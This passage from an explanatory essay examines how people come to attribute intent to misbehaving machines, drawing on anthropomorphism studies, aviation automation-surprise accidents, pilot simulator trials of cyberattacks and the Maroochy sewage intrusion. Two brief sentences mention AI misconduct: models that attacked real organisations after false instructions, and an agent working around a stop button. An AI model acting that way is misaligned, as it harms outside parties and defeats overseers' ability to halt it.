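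A more ambitious theory holds that evolution has made people oversensitive to signs of other agents, especially in danger. Mistaking the wind for a lion wastes a little time, but failing to notice a real lion can be fatal, so natural selection should favour false alarms. The psychologist Justin Barrett called the supposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device, and he and others used it to help explain belief in gods and spirits. It would also explain why frightened people suspect an intruder when a machine malfunctions.

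The theory predicts that people under threat will detect more agents that aren't there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested this in a series of experiments and mostly found no such effect. In related work, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) reported that people who had just experienced a loss of control saw more objects in images of random dots and were more inclined to believe in conspiracies, but van Elk and Lodder (2018) couldn't reproduce the effect on pattern perception.

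A defender of the theory could fairly say that the threats were too mild, since a laboratory can't ethically frighten people very much, but that leaves the theory with little direct support. Detecting an agent is also different from explaining what a known object does. A guard who hears footsteps and thinks someone is there is detecting an agent, whereas the operator already knows the pump is there and is wondering how to explain its behavior. The failed experiments on threat count mostly against the claim about detection, and the 2010 experiments don't depend on that claim.

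Waytz also argues that people see minds in things when something prompts them to, such as unpredictable behaviour, rather than everywhere by default. This view seems to fit the evidence better, and it's more useful to a responder because she can check whether the prompts are present. If the pump is unpredictable, out of her control and doing damage, it will probably seem intentional to her even if the cause is a corroded sensor.

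### Dropping the giraffe and throwing it away

Some failures look more deliberate than others. The psychologist Bernard Weiner found that people judge someone's failure by whether that person could have avoided it. A student who fails a test after studying hard gets sympathy, while one who fails after partying gets annoyance and perhaps no help.

*When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) tested whether people treat robots the same way by showing 63 participants videos of a small humanoid robot failing at seven tasks. In one task, the robot was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half of the participants saw it drop the giraffe, as if it lacked the ability. The others saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it weren't trying. Participants rated how much control the robot had and how much it made its own decisions, and these ratings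 were combined into an agency score from 1 to 5.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Apparent lack of ability | Apparent lack of effort | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 | Yes |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | Yes |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 | No |
| Wish to put the robot away | 1.81 | 1.94 | No |

People saw more agency in the robots that threw things and blamed them more. But they were no angrier with those robots and no keener to put them away, unlike in Weiner's research on humans. Even the higher agency score was below the middle of the scale.

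The two sets of videos also differed in how surprising they were. After van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for how predictable participants found the robot, the difference in agency shrank but remained, while the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. This fits the 2010 experiments. However, the adjustment can't establish cause, because participants gave all their ratings at the same time, and a robot that seems to make its own decisions may seem less predictable for that reason.

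The researchers had staged both kinds of failure. The robot that threw the giraffe had no more choice than the robot that dropped it, so the difference in agency was entirely in the viewers' minds. They seem to have noticed competence. A robot that grasps a toy firmly looks as if it could have put it in the box, and a pump that starts smoothly each time looks as if it could have stayed off. But a pump in automatic mode also starts smoothly, and so does a working pump that receives false signals from a broken sensor. Skilled-looking movement shows that part of the system is working, but it is little evidence of why the system did the wrong thing.

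### Belief or manner of speaking

Someone who says that her computer hates her probably doesn't believe it, but Nicholas Epley, who co-authored the three-factor theory, thinks such remarks are more than a way of talking. When a car starts normally, he told Chicago Booth, the driver makes no inferences about it, but when it doesn't start, "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it." If he is wrong and people only talk this way, the experiments show something about language and a responder has little to worry about.

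The simplest way to find out is to ask people how far a robot appears to have a mind of its own, but asking can suggest that it might have one. Van der Woerdt and Haselager checked for this by counting how often participants chose the lowest option, in most cases "not at all". Participants chose it in 44% of their answers about the robots that dropped things and 26% of their answers about the robots that threw them. Many people therefore felt free to reject the idea, though a rating of 2 out of 5 could still mean either that they faintly believed it or that they were playing along.

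This is why Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues scanned people's brains. When participants rated the unpredictable gadgets, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, was more active, and so was a network that people use to think about other minds. An area that responds to lifelike movement was not active, and the team argued that a simple reaction to unpredictability didn't fit the results either. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in a machine "may not be mere metaphor".

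The scans are some evidence that people believe a failing machine has a mind, but they are not conclusive. The same part of the brain is active in many kinds of thinking, so its activity doesn't identify a particular thought. People can also think about a mind without believing it exists. A reader wondering why Hamlet hesitates would probably show similar activity while knowing that Hamlet is fictional.

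Bhatti and Robert, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, argue that researchers need to separate "mindless" from "mindful" anthropomorphism and measure each. Roughly, mindless anthropomorphism is an automatic response that a person might disown on reflection, and mindful anthropomorphism is a considered view. Swearing at a printer is usually mindless. An automatic response can still influence what a responder does in the first few minutes, before she has reflected.

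It can also be unclear whose mind people are describing. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, showed 99 students a video of a robot chatting with someone about college football. They told some students that the robot was acting on its own and others that a person in another room was controlling it. The researchers expected the independent robot to seem more human, but students attributed more humanlike social qualities to the remote-controlled one. The students were probably describing the person in the other room, as Crowell and colleagues suggest. Similarly, an operator who calls the pump "devious" may mean that she suspects an intruder, so her colleagues should ask whether she is describing the pump or a person.

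People's actions are probably a better test than their words of whether they believe a machine has intent. The viewers who blamed the giraffe-throwing robot had no greater wish to put it away, which suggests the blame was more a manner of speaking than a firm belief, although it's easy to be relaxed about a robot in a video. People's predictions would be an even better test. If the operator expects the pump to stay off once she has opened the breaker, she was just expressing annoyance when she said "it has a mind of its own". A colleague can find out by asking her what she thinks will happen next.

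### From students to control rooms

None of these experiments tested trained responders. Crowell and colleagues' participants were undergraduates aged 18 to 22 who watched a video of about three and a half minutes for course credit. Van der Woerdt and Haselager recruited participants from a university and paid them with a €5 gift certificate. Both studies used the same model of humanoid robot, a Nao, which is less than two feet tall. Crowell and colleagues think their students may have found it toylike, which could explain why the students unexpectedly gave the Nao fewer humanlike traits than a taller robot that looked much less human.

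The theory gives reasons to expect both more and less anthropomorphism from professionals. An engineer who knows that a corroded sensor makes a pump cycle on and off can explain the behavior without inventing a mind. She can also read the logs and test the sensor, which no participant could do. But the outcome matters much more to her than to a student with a dollar at stake, and she may be tired and short of time. Training doesn't stop people from talking about machines as agents, since pilots do it too, but research on students can't show whether training stops professionals from acting on the idea.

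The direction of the effect probably applies to crisis responders better than its size does. Unpredictable things seemed to have more of a mind in several experiments with different materials, including gadgets, robots and a dog, and at least one experiment came from a separate team. It would be surprising if engineers were completely unaffected. But a difference of 0.68 on a five-point scale, in ratings of a toy-sized robot, is not a good basis for estimating how often a plant operator will wrongly suspect an intruder.

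The machines in these studies also had no intentions, so the only mistake the experiments could reveal was seeing intent where there was none. People often made that mistake, but a sense of intent is still useful evidence if people have it more often when an act is deliberate than when it isn't. The experiments don't show how often people sense intent when there really is an intruder, or when an AI agent really is working around the stop button. They could fail to sense it in just those cases, because an intruder who makes small changes at regular times gives the operator nothing unpredictable to explain. To measure how useful the first impression is, researchers would have to show experienced responders a mixture of faults, attacks and agent misbehaviour, record what they thought in the first minute, and compare that with the true causes.

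## Checking what the automation was designed and told to do

An operator who feels that her pump is defying her can check what its controller is set to do. If the settings explain the restarts, she doesn't need to attribute them to an intruder or a wilful machine. The best evidence on this check comes from aviation, because airliners carry recorders that let investigators compare what the crew said with what the automation was doing at that moment. Several aircraft that seemed to be fighting their pilots were operating as designed, sometimes on bad data.

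### Automation surprise

When computers began to fly airliners, the researcher Earl Wiener watched crews at work. According to Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, he found that crews wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into this state, and what it would do next. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, paraphrase remarks from their own studies of pilots that could also have been made about an awkward colleague, including "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and "Stop interrupting me while I am busy".

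Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings described the experience in a 1997 handbook chapter called "Automation Surprises". An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operators did not expect, and they notice only once the effects appear. The problem starts earlier, when a pilot enters a wrong value or the automation changes its own settings in response to something it senses. From then on, the crew are wrong about what the system will do. Nothing looks wrong until the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

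Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command and gives weak feedback, and its users don't fully understand it. They trace this to automation that has gained autonomy (how much it does unprompted), authority (how much of the aircraft it can control) and complexity (how many settings it has and how they interact) without giving correspondingly more feedback. A crew can then see that something is steering the aircraft but can't see the rule it follows. Woods and Sarter quote a writer's joking definition of an "agent" as a program so obscure that its user must think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person", which describes the pilot's position quite well.

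### Mode errors and mistaken mental models

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to its controls and sensors. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. At the water plant it might go like this:

1. The pump's controller is in manual, where the stop button keeps the pump off until someone restarts it.
2. After a brief power cut, the controller switches itself to automatic, where the button ends only the current cycle.
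3. A small lamp shows the change, but the operator is busy and doesn't look at it.
4. She presses stop, expecting the pump to stay off. It stops, which seems to confirm that she was right.
5. The water passes the set mark and the pump starts again.

To her, the pump seemed to carry out her command and then reverse it. Woods and Sarter attribute this to both the user and the machine, because it takes a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to one button in two ways. They regard changes that nobody directly commanded, like the one in step 2, as a major cause of breakdowns between pilots and automation.

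Reading the lamp would help her only if she knew what automatic mode does. It wouldn't help if she had a faulty mental model of the system, such as believing that the stop button overrides automatic mode. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, argue that pilots need to know what a mode controls, where it gets its data and targets, and what it does when it reaches those targets, but not the engineering behind it.

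In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro separates surprises caused by an inadequate mental model from those caused by inadequate information about what the automation is doing. During an incident, an operator who lacks information can often get it by looking, but one with a wrong model will misread what she finds and is better off asking someone who knows the system.

### What 200 pilots said about their last surprise

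Researchers disagree about whether automation surprises come from lapses by individual pilots. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used a survey to compare two models. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, reliable automation makes pilots complacent, so they stop checking and lose track of the situation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field's model, which De Boer and Dekker call a sense-making model, holds that crews constantly fit what they observe to what they expect, often from ambiguous information, and are surprised when the fit fails. De Boer and Dekker attribute the breakdown to how crew, aircraft and circumstances interact.

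The researchers recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' association, websites and pre-flight briefings, and received 200 questionnaires. The median respondent had flown 7,500 hours. The questionnaire asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 reported an event. One described an aircraft that can turn back towards the start of an approach when the crew programs a new approach. This pilot wrote that the reason is clear, but that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

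| Measure | Individual-error model predicts | Sense-making model predicts | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust in the automation, from 1 (none) to 6 | A considerable loss, even after one event | Not necessarily any loss | 59% reported none, and 9% chose 4 or higher |
| Who or what discovered the surprise | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot, without outside help | Themselves 89%, an alert 7%, the other pilot 5% |
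| Causes of the last event (several allowed) | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | System malfunction 63%, wrong manual input 24%, lack of system knowledge 19% |
| How often each cause plays a part in general, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often) | As above | As above | Wrong input 3.4, lack of knowledge 3.1, too much trust 2.9, poor awareness 2.6 |

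De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data fit the sense-making model. The result on trust does seem to fit, but the result on discovery is weaker evidence. Pilots who never noticed a surprise couldn't report it, and those rescued by an alert may prefer to remember noticing the surprise themselves. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that memory and self-esteem could have affected the answers.

The result on causes is the shakiest. Most pilots blamed a malfunction, which neither model predicts. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as lack of understanding, arguing that airliner systems very rarely break or contain design errors. That's plausible, but nobody examined the aircraft. They also report that pilots named too much trust 38 times, or 12% of the 315 causes given, but their 63% for malfunction is a share of the 180 events. Measured the same way, too much trust comes to 21%. If the 19% for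 lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots named too much trust slightly more often, which would favour the other model. Dekker had also argued for years against explaining accidents by individual error, so he wasn't neutral between the two models.

The reinterpreted answers matter most to a responder. If De Boer and Dekker are right about them, trained pilots who don't understand what the automation is doing tend to conclude, wrongly, that it is broken. This suggests that professionals may mistake instructed behaviour for a fault more often than for intent. None of the four measures covered whether the aircraft had seemed to act on purpose, so the survey can't show whether this is true.

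Pilots experience about three of these events a year on average, rarely with serious consequences, according to *Automation surprise*, a companion paper by de Boer and Hurts on the same survey.

### Where the surprises come from

In reports that US airline crews filed with a national safety database in 2012, Trippe and Mauro found 234 cases in which the automation had surprised the pilots. In 64% of them, the aircraft had substantially changed its speed or position without the crew noticing. Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger in 213 cases. It was the pilots' own actions in 66% of these, the automation or another aircraft system in 24%, and weather or other outside conditions in most of the rest.

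In 52% of the cases that began with a pilot's action, the crew were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another 20% they were dealing with an equipment problem. Typically, a controller changed the route, a pilot made an error typing the change into the flight computer, and some time later the aircraft turned the wrong way. Pilots' actions had also led to all 11 of the cases Trippe and Mauro could trace in which the computer dropped a point from the route, although pilots complain that the computers "drop" points as if by their own choice.

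So a crew wondering why the aircraft has just turned should probably first check what they typed. The figures are rough because analysts inferred many of the sequences from the pilots' accounts, and reports that attributed the problem to a broken component rarely included what the mechanics found. The analysts also had no separate category for deliberate interference, so the study can't show how rare it is.

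Du and colleagues used accident databases to model how the causes combine. They note that one surprise sharply raises a crew's workload, which may lead to more surprises. A series of strange events can therefore have a single origin, with the crew's own hurried inputs causing some of the later events. To the crew, the machine might seem to be resisting every attempt to stop it.

Automation can also do what its designers intended, but in circumstances they did not intend it for. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) calls such systems literal-minded because they can't tell whether the world matches their model of it. Their actions would be right if that model were correct. Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents. A partial example is the Anthropic models that attacked real organisations after being wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. But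 unlike the motor that trims an aircraft's tail, a language model can notice evidence that its instructions are wrong, so false instructions excuse less of what an agent does.

### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the aircraft by hand on approach to Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally moved the go lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) notes that the go lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as the fingers when they grip the knob.

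The crew saw the thrust rise and the aircraft level off above its descent path. Within about five seconds the captain had identified the cause. He told the first officer, "You, you triggered the GO lever", and instructed him to disengage it. Eight seconds after the captain's remark, one of them switched on both autopilots, probably to return to the descent path. But go-around mode was still on, and selecting landing mode alone could not cancel it. The autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, pushed the control wheel to descend.

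The wheel moves the elevators, which are flaps at the back of the tail. The autopilots responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface they are attached to. In about 18 seconds it moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. For a while the elevators and stabiliser roughly cancelled each other out and the aircraft descended, so pushing the wheel may have seemed to work.

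The Commission could not establish what the captain thought was happening. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on. He may have believed that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode, or thought, from his experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. The recorded remarks show bewilderment ("How come like this?"), but nothing in them suggests that either man thought the aircraft was acting on purpose.

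The first officer disconnected the autopilots after 31 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. Two seconds later he reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down, yeah". Automatic stall protection then added thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over, abandoned the landing and applied full power. The aircraft climbed until its nose pointed more than 52 degrees upwards, then stalled. It crashed 100 seconds after the first officer had moved the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

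Japan's aviation authority afterwards told another airline to stress a check from the aircraft's manual. If the controls behave abnormally in landing or go-around mode, pilots should check whether the autopilot is engaged and, if it is, disconnect it and take over. Doing this in the first few seconds would probably have been enough, but half a minute later the crew also needed to check the stabiliser's position and reset it.

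The captain had read the mode correctly and twice reminded the first officer that go-around was still engaged, but he apparently didn't know what the autopilot would do in that mode if someone pushed against it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission blamed the crew's poor understanding partly on unclear manuals, and noted that no warning directly alerted them to the stabiliser. Airbus had already offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard against it in go-around mode above 400 feet, but had not made it mandatory. China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

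### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected and the crew began receiving a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, while they were still assessing the warnings, the nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured.

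The pilots treated the problem as one that might recur and diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia, a decision they could make without knowing why the nose had dropped. They landed about fifty minutes after the first drop. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, calls their response timely and appropriate.

The A330 has three units that measure its motion through the air. One had started sending wrong values, probably because it was labelling one measurement as another. An altitude, for example, could arrive marked as an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too large. The flight-control computers normally averaged the angles from the first two units and compared them with the third. If the first or second deviated, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.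 This method worked very well unless a second false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers could then accept the second spike, and they lowered the nose as they would for an aircraft in danger of stalling.

The accident therefore combined a fault in one unit with computers that worked as designed. Comparing instruments fed by different units would have exposed the fault, since the other two units worked normally throughout, but it would not have shown the crew that the computers were about to act on the bad data. The faulty unit sent false angles marked as valid, and the display showed no relevant fault message for them.

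The ATSB never found out what triggered the failure. It considered software bugs, temperature, vibration and interference from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. It could neither confirm nor rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere. The same unit had failed in the same way in 2006, and a different unit did so in December 2008, which counts against outside interference, even though a nearby military transmitter can make it look plausible. These three cases were the only ones known in more than 128 million hours of operation, so no pilot could have learned to recognise the failure from experience. Even so, switching the unit off and on again cured it.

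### Two Lion Air crews and one fault

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots about the program. In October 2018 the sensor on one Lion Air aircraft gave false readings, and two crews had to deal with the effects on consecutive flights.

The first crew flew from Denpasar to Jakarta as Flight 43. As they took off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, and another warning showed that the two airspeed readings disagreed. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the crew worked out that the captain's display was unreliable and had the copilot fly. After the automation had trimmed the nose down three times, they cut electric power to the stabiliser's motor. They worked through their checklists and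 carried on to Jakarta.

They did this without knowing about MCAS. They seem to have treated the problem as an unreliable display and then as a runaway stabiliser. The drill for a runaway stabiliser also stops MCAS, so a rough diagnosis was enough to lead them to the right switch.

The next crew doesn't seem to have heard about that switch. According to AviationNews.eu, the preliminary investigation report doesn't state that the captain of the earlier flight recorded the runaway-stabiliser checklist in the maintenance documents. An engineer in Jakarta worked on the airspeed and altitude disagreements that the earlier crew had logged, which were symptoms of the bad sensor.

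The next morning the aircraft took off as Flight 610, and the captain's stick shaker started again. According to Barshi and colleagues, warnings then appeared that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the captain called for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it. They then retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS because it worked only with the flaps up.

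Pulling back on the column didn't stop the nose from going down. On this aircraft, a switch under the cockpit floor lets the pilot stop the stabiliser's motor by pulling back if a failed autopilot is driving it, but Boeing had disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. So a pilot who couldn't tell which system was moving the stabiliser couldn't predict whether pulling back would help. Barshi and colleagues say such a system is completely predictable to its designer but appears unpredictable to the pilot. MCAS could also stop after ten seconds and start again five seconds later, which would look a lot like persistence.

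The captain countered each of 21 MCAS activations with a thumb switch that trims the nose up. He didn't mention this, so the first officer may not have known that anything was wrong with the trim. When the captain handed over the controls, the first officer didn't trim up enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The crew could have discovered that the stall warning was false by comparing the left and right instruments. If they had watched the trim wheel, they would have seen that something was driving the stabiliser. After the first MCAS activation, the captain had the flaps partly extended again, which disabled MCAS, but someone later raised them, and the published transcript contains no discussion of this. If the crew had noticed that the nose-down commands came only with the flaps up, they could have left the flaps out and probably landed safely, even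 without knowing why it worked.

Roger Cox, a retired US accident investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew coped and the next did not. Part of the answer may be that the first crew identified the bad display early and dealt with the trim openly, while the second captain dealt with it alone. The first crew also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, free to watch. But two flights are too few to tell which of these mattered, and the first crew's success was not assured. According to the official findings, which AirInsight reproduces, both crews had difficulty holding their flight path, and the first only "eventually" recognised that the stabiliser was moving.

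Knowing about MCAS wasn't always enough to prevent a crash either. Boeing publicised it after the Lion Air crash, and in March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut power to the stabiliser motor as instructed. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed.

### Four checks and the time they take

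These accidents and surveys suggest four things to check when automation seems to have a will of its own:

- **Mode.** Read which mode is active, then say aloud what that mode should do next. If nobody in the room can say, find someone who can before trying to overpower it.
- **Inputs.** Find out which sensors feed the action and whether their readings are physically possible.
- **Recent commands.** Ask everyone what they have pressed, typed or switched in the past few minutes, and whether someone else asked for it. For an AI agent, this includes its instructions and any text that it has read since.
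- **Independent instruments.** Compare the reading with one from a separate source. Two displays that share a sensor will agree even when it is wrong.

If a machine is behaving as its settings say it should, it is much less likely to be acting with intent of its own. A person may still be behind the malfunction, though, because an intruder can change a setting or falsify a reading.

The checks also take time that a crew may not have. The stabiliser on Flight 140 took 18 seconds to reach a position from which the aircraft was hard to save. Boeing assumed, following US guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Flight 610 stayed in the air for more than ten minutes, which may have been enough for all four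 checks, but the captain's controls were shaking throughout, and Barshi and colleagues think fear probably reduced the crew's ability to reason through a complex problem.

For this reason, it often makes sense to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards. One training manager told Woods and Sarter, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." This works only if the pilot knows which system to disconnect and can still fly the aircraft without it. On Qantas 72, the autopilot was already off when the flight-control computers, a separate system, lowered the nose.

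## Telling a fault from a human attack

A setting or a bad reading can explain what a machine did without showing what caused that setting or reading. If the operator finds her pump in automatic mode, she still doesn't know whether a power cut, a colleague, or a stranger using the remote-maintenance link put it there. In flight simulators, researchers can safely attack a pilot's instruments and watch how the pilot handles this question. The real cases come from industrial plants, where people have made both mistakes, treating a fault as an attack or an attack as a fault.

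### Thirty pilots and three attacks

For *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator built from two gaming computers, making four flights of about half an hour each. The first flight was for practice, and each of the other three included a simulated attack by someone on the ground with a radio transmitter.

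One attack targeted the collision avoidance system, which exchanges radio messages with nearby aircraft and orders the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. The attacker faked nearby aircraft up to ten times in a flight. Another attack sent false radar echoes to the ground proximity warning system, which called out "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up" when the aircraft was about 500 feet up and close to landing. The third replaced the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway at a fixed angle, with a copy that led to a point two kilometres too far along.

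| System attacked | First response | What the pilots did next | Use of the system afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning | 20 went around, 10 landed despite the alarm | Of the 20, 11 switched the system off, 8 landed with the alarm sounding and 1 went around again | 12 switched it off |
| Collision avoidance | All but one obeyed its orders while it was fully on | 22 continued on their route, 6 took extra avoiding action, 2 returned to the airport they had left | 15 turned it down so that it gave no orders, 11 put it on standby, 4 left it on |
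| Landing guidance | 26 went around, 4 corrected their height and landed | 23 of the 26 landed at the second attempt, 3 at the third | 8 kept only its left-right guidance, 18 used another way of landing |

Most of the pilots worked out that the collision and terrain alarms were false. Some said they get at most one order a year from the collision avoidance system, so several in half an hour looked wrong, and air traffic control couldn't see the other aircraft. The false glideslope was harder to spot because it set off no alarm. Pilots typically noticed it only when lights beside the runway showed that they were too high. On average, they abandoned the approach at 930 feet, a little over a minute from touchdown.

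Pilots can recognise a false alarm without recognising an attack, though. Most handled the attacks as they would a fault, by ignoring the system, turning it down or using another. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues report asking them about confidence, workload, trust and safety, but not about the cause. The pilots also knew that the study concerned cyberattacks on aircraft, though not which systems would be attacked or when. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what pilots do under attack, but not a reliable guide to how often they would suspect one on an ordinary flight.

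Their responses kept every aircraft safe, but 26 of the 30 pilots ended the flight with less protection against a real collision. Pilots received an average of 4.5 false orders before turning the collision avoidance system down. An attacker who wanted aircraft to fly without that protection could get most pilots to remove it themselves. These results may overstate how readily an airline crew would do so, since a second pilot could have shared the work of dealing with the alarms, and 26 participants felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator.

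### Pilots who didn't know what the study was about

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, told pilots that the experiment was about cockpit design. The pilots flew by hand towards a radio beacon near Munich and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. Normally a needle in the cockpit swings round when the aircraft passes over the beacon. In one group, the attack made the needle swing about eight miles early, so the pilots seemed to have flown past their turn.

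Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning condition, air traffic control said that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and then refused further radio contact. The warning was a false alarm for the group that faced no attack.

| Situation | Turned at the right point | Turned too early |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, with a warning | 7 | 3 |
| Attack, no warning | 4 | 6 |
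| No attack, false warning | 8 | 3 |
| No attack, no warning | 11 | 0 |

The attack clearly hurt performance. The pilots who faced it averaged about 6,060 flying hours, compared with 950 for the others, so inexperience doesn't explain their mistakes. The warning seems to have helped those under attack and harmed those who weren't, but with 21 pilots neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison of the two groups also counts each pilot twice, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

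False warnings may do harm, which matters for anyone considering announcing a possible attack as a precaution. After a false warning from the controller, three of eleven pilots turned at the wrong place, although nothing else was wrong. The false warning also raised the pilots' ratings of their workload from 24 to 37 out of 100, not far below the 42 that warned pilots reported during a real attack. Pilots said afterwards that they wanted to know which equipment was affected and what might follow. Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that name the affected system and state how certain the threat is.

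They also report that the pilots did not consider a cyberattack while trying to solve the problem. A trial by French and Israeli aviation authorities found the same thing with full crews. In *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes*, Eymoz, Geslain, Jacquemin and colleagues (2023) put eight two-person crews through what looked like a routine session in a Boeing 737 simulator. All the crews first studied a decoy computer module about the rudder, and the test group also studied one about cyber threats to modern aircraft.

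Five attacks followed on a single flight from Lyon to Bergamo:

1. A false signal made the controller see the aircraft 500 feet below its real altitude.
2. A message that seemed to come from the airline gave a new weight for the loaded aircraft, nearly five tonnes too low.
3. The fuel gauges began to rise during the descent.
4. The GPS position drifted by about 100 metres a minute during the approach.
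5. A false terrain alarm sounded when the crew could already see the runway.

Half of the crews had read about such attacks in a computer module shortly before the flight. One of these crews mentioned cybersecurity once, but otherwise nobody suspected an attack, either during the flight or in the debriefings. The module evidently wasn't enough, though eight crews are too few to tell what better training would achieve.

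The crews still flew safely throughout. They questioned controllers, compared instruments and chose sensible alternatives. They did best with the drifting GPS and the terrain alarm, where a warning sounded and they had a procedure to follow. They had neither for the rising fuel gauges, and they didn't diagnose the problem clearly or respond adequately. Fuel can't increase in flight, so the previous section's check of whether a reading is physically possible would have exposed the false value if the crews had thought to apply it.

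Less experienced pilots also think of a fault first. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested how 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna responded to spoofing, which means sending counterfeit signals that a receiver accepts as real. All of the students seem to have first assumed that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, even though a questionnaire beforehand had asked them about GPS and its risks. The most experienced students reacted faster than the beginners (42 seconds on average, compared with 52) but were no less likely to look for evidence that confirmed their first idea. One analyst judged this by watching them, so it is only a rough observation.

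Another problem is that two of the three scenarios changed the airspeed reading, but aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, not GPS. A student who saw the reading fall to zero and concluded that the instrument had failed was reasoning quite well.

The three studies suggest that pilots usually mistake deliberate interference for an equipment fault, even though people in the earlier experiments readily saw intent in computers and robots. Pilots practise for faults throughout their careers and have very rarely met an attack, so a fault is a reasonable first guess. A false needle swing also looks like normal operation rather than defiance.

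### Attacks that passed for faults

Something similar happened at Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, in early 2000. In the council's new sewer control system, a central computer sent orders by radio to 142 pumping stations. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022), the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day until late January, when the number rose sharply.

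The council thought the new system was faulty. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge, said later that at first it was easier to blame installation errors. The contractor, Hunter Watertech, came back, reinstalled all the software and checked everything. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, reports that the stations' settings then kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself.

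The system had kept no record of its radio traffic, so a Hunter Watertech employee called Yager began logging it. Many of the bad messages seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there and found the equipment working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's identification number from 14 to 3. The station's genuine messages would now carry the number 3, so any message from "14" had to be false. On 16 March, nearly two months after the trouble began, he exchanged messages with a sender still using the number 14. When he blocked it, the intruder began to use the number 1.

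The intruder was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech, resigned in December 1999 and then failed to get a job with the council. He was driving around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and a stolen station controller. The wrong diagnosis had let him continue for nearly two months, and discovering that a person was responsible didn't stop him. The worst spill came ten days later and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. Police caught him on 23 April, after he had disabled the alarms at four stations that evening.

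Boden argued at his trial that a malfunction or staff error could have produced some of the messages. On one day, the same message had come from three different addresses, and the prosecution attributed only one of the three messages to him. Engineers replied that maintenance workers had sent the others while trying to undo the damage. The court convicted him, and Queensland Judgments (2002) records a sentence of two years' imprisonment. But his defence shows how a repair team's own actions can make the evidence harder to interpret. The new system probably also had some faults, since investigators blamed a person for many of its problems but not all.

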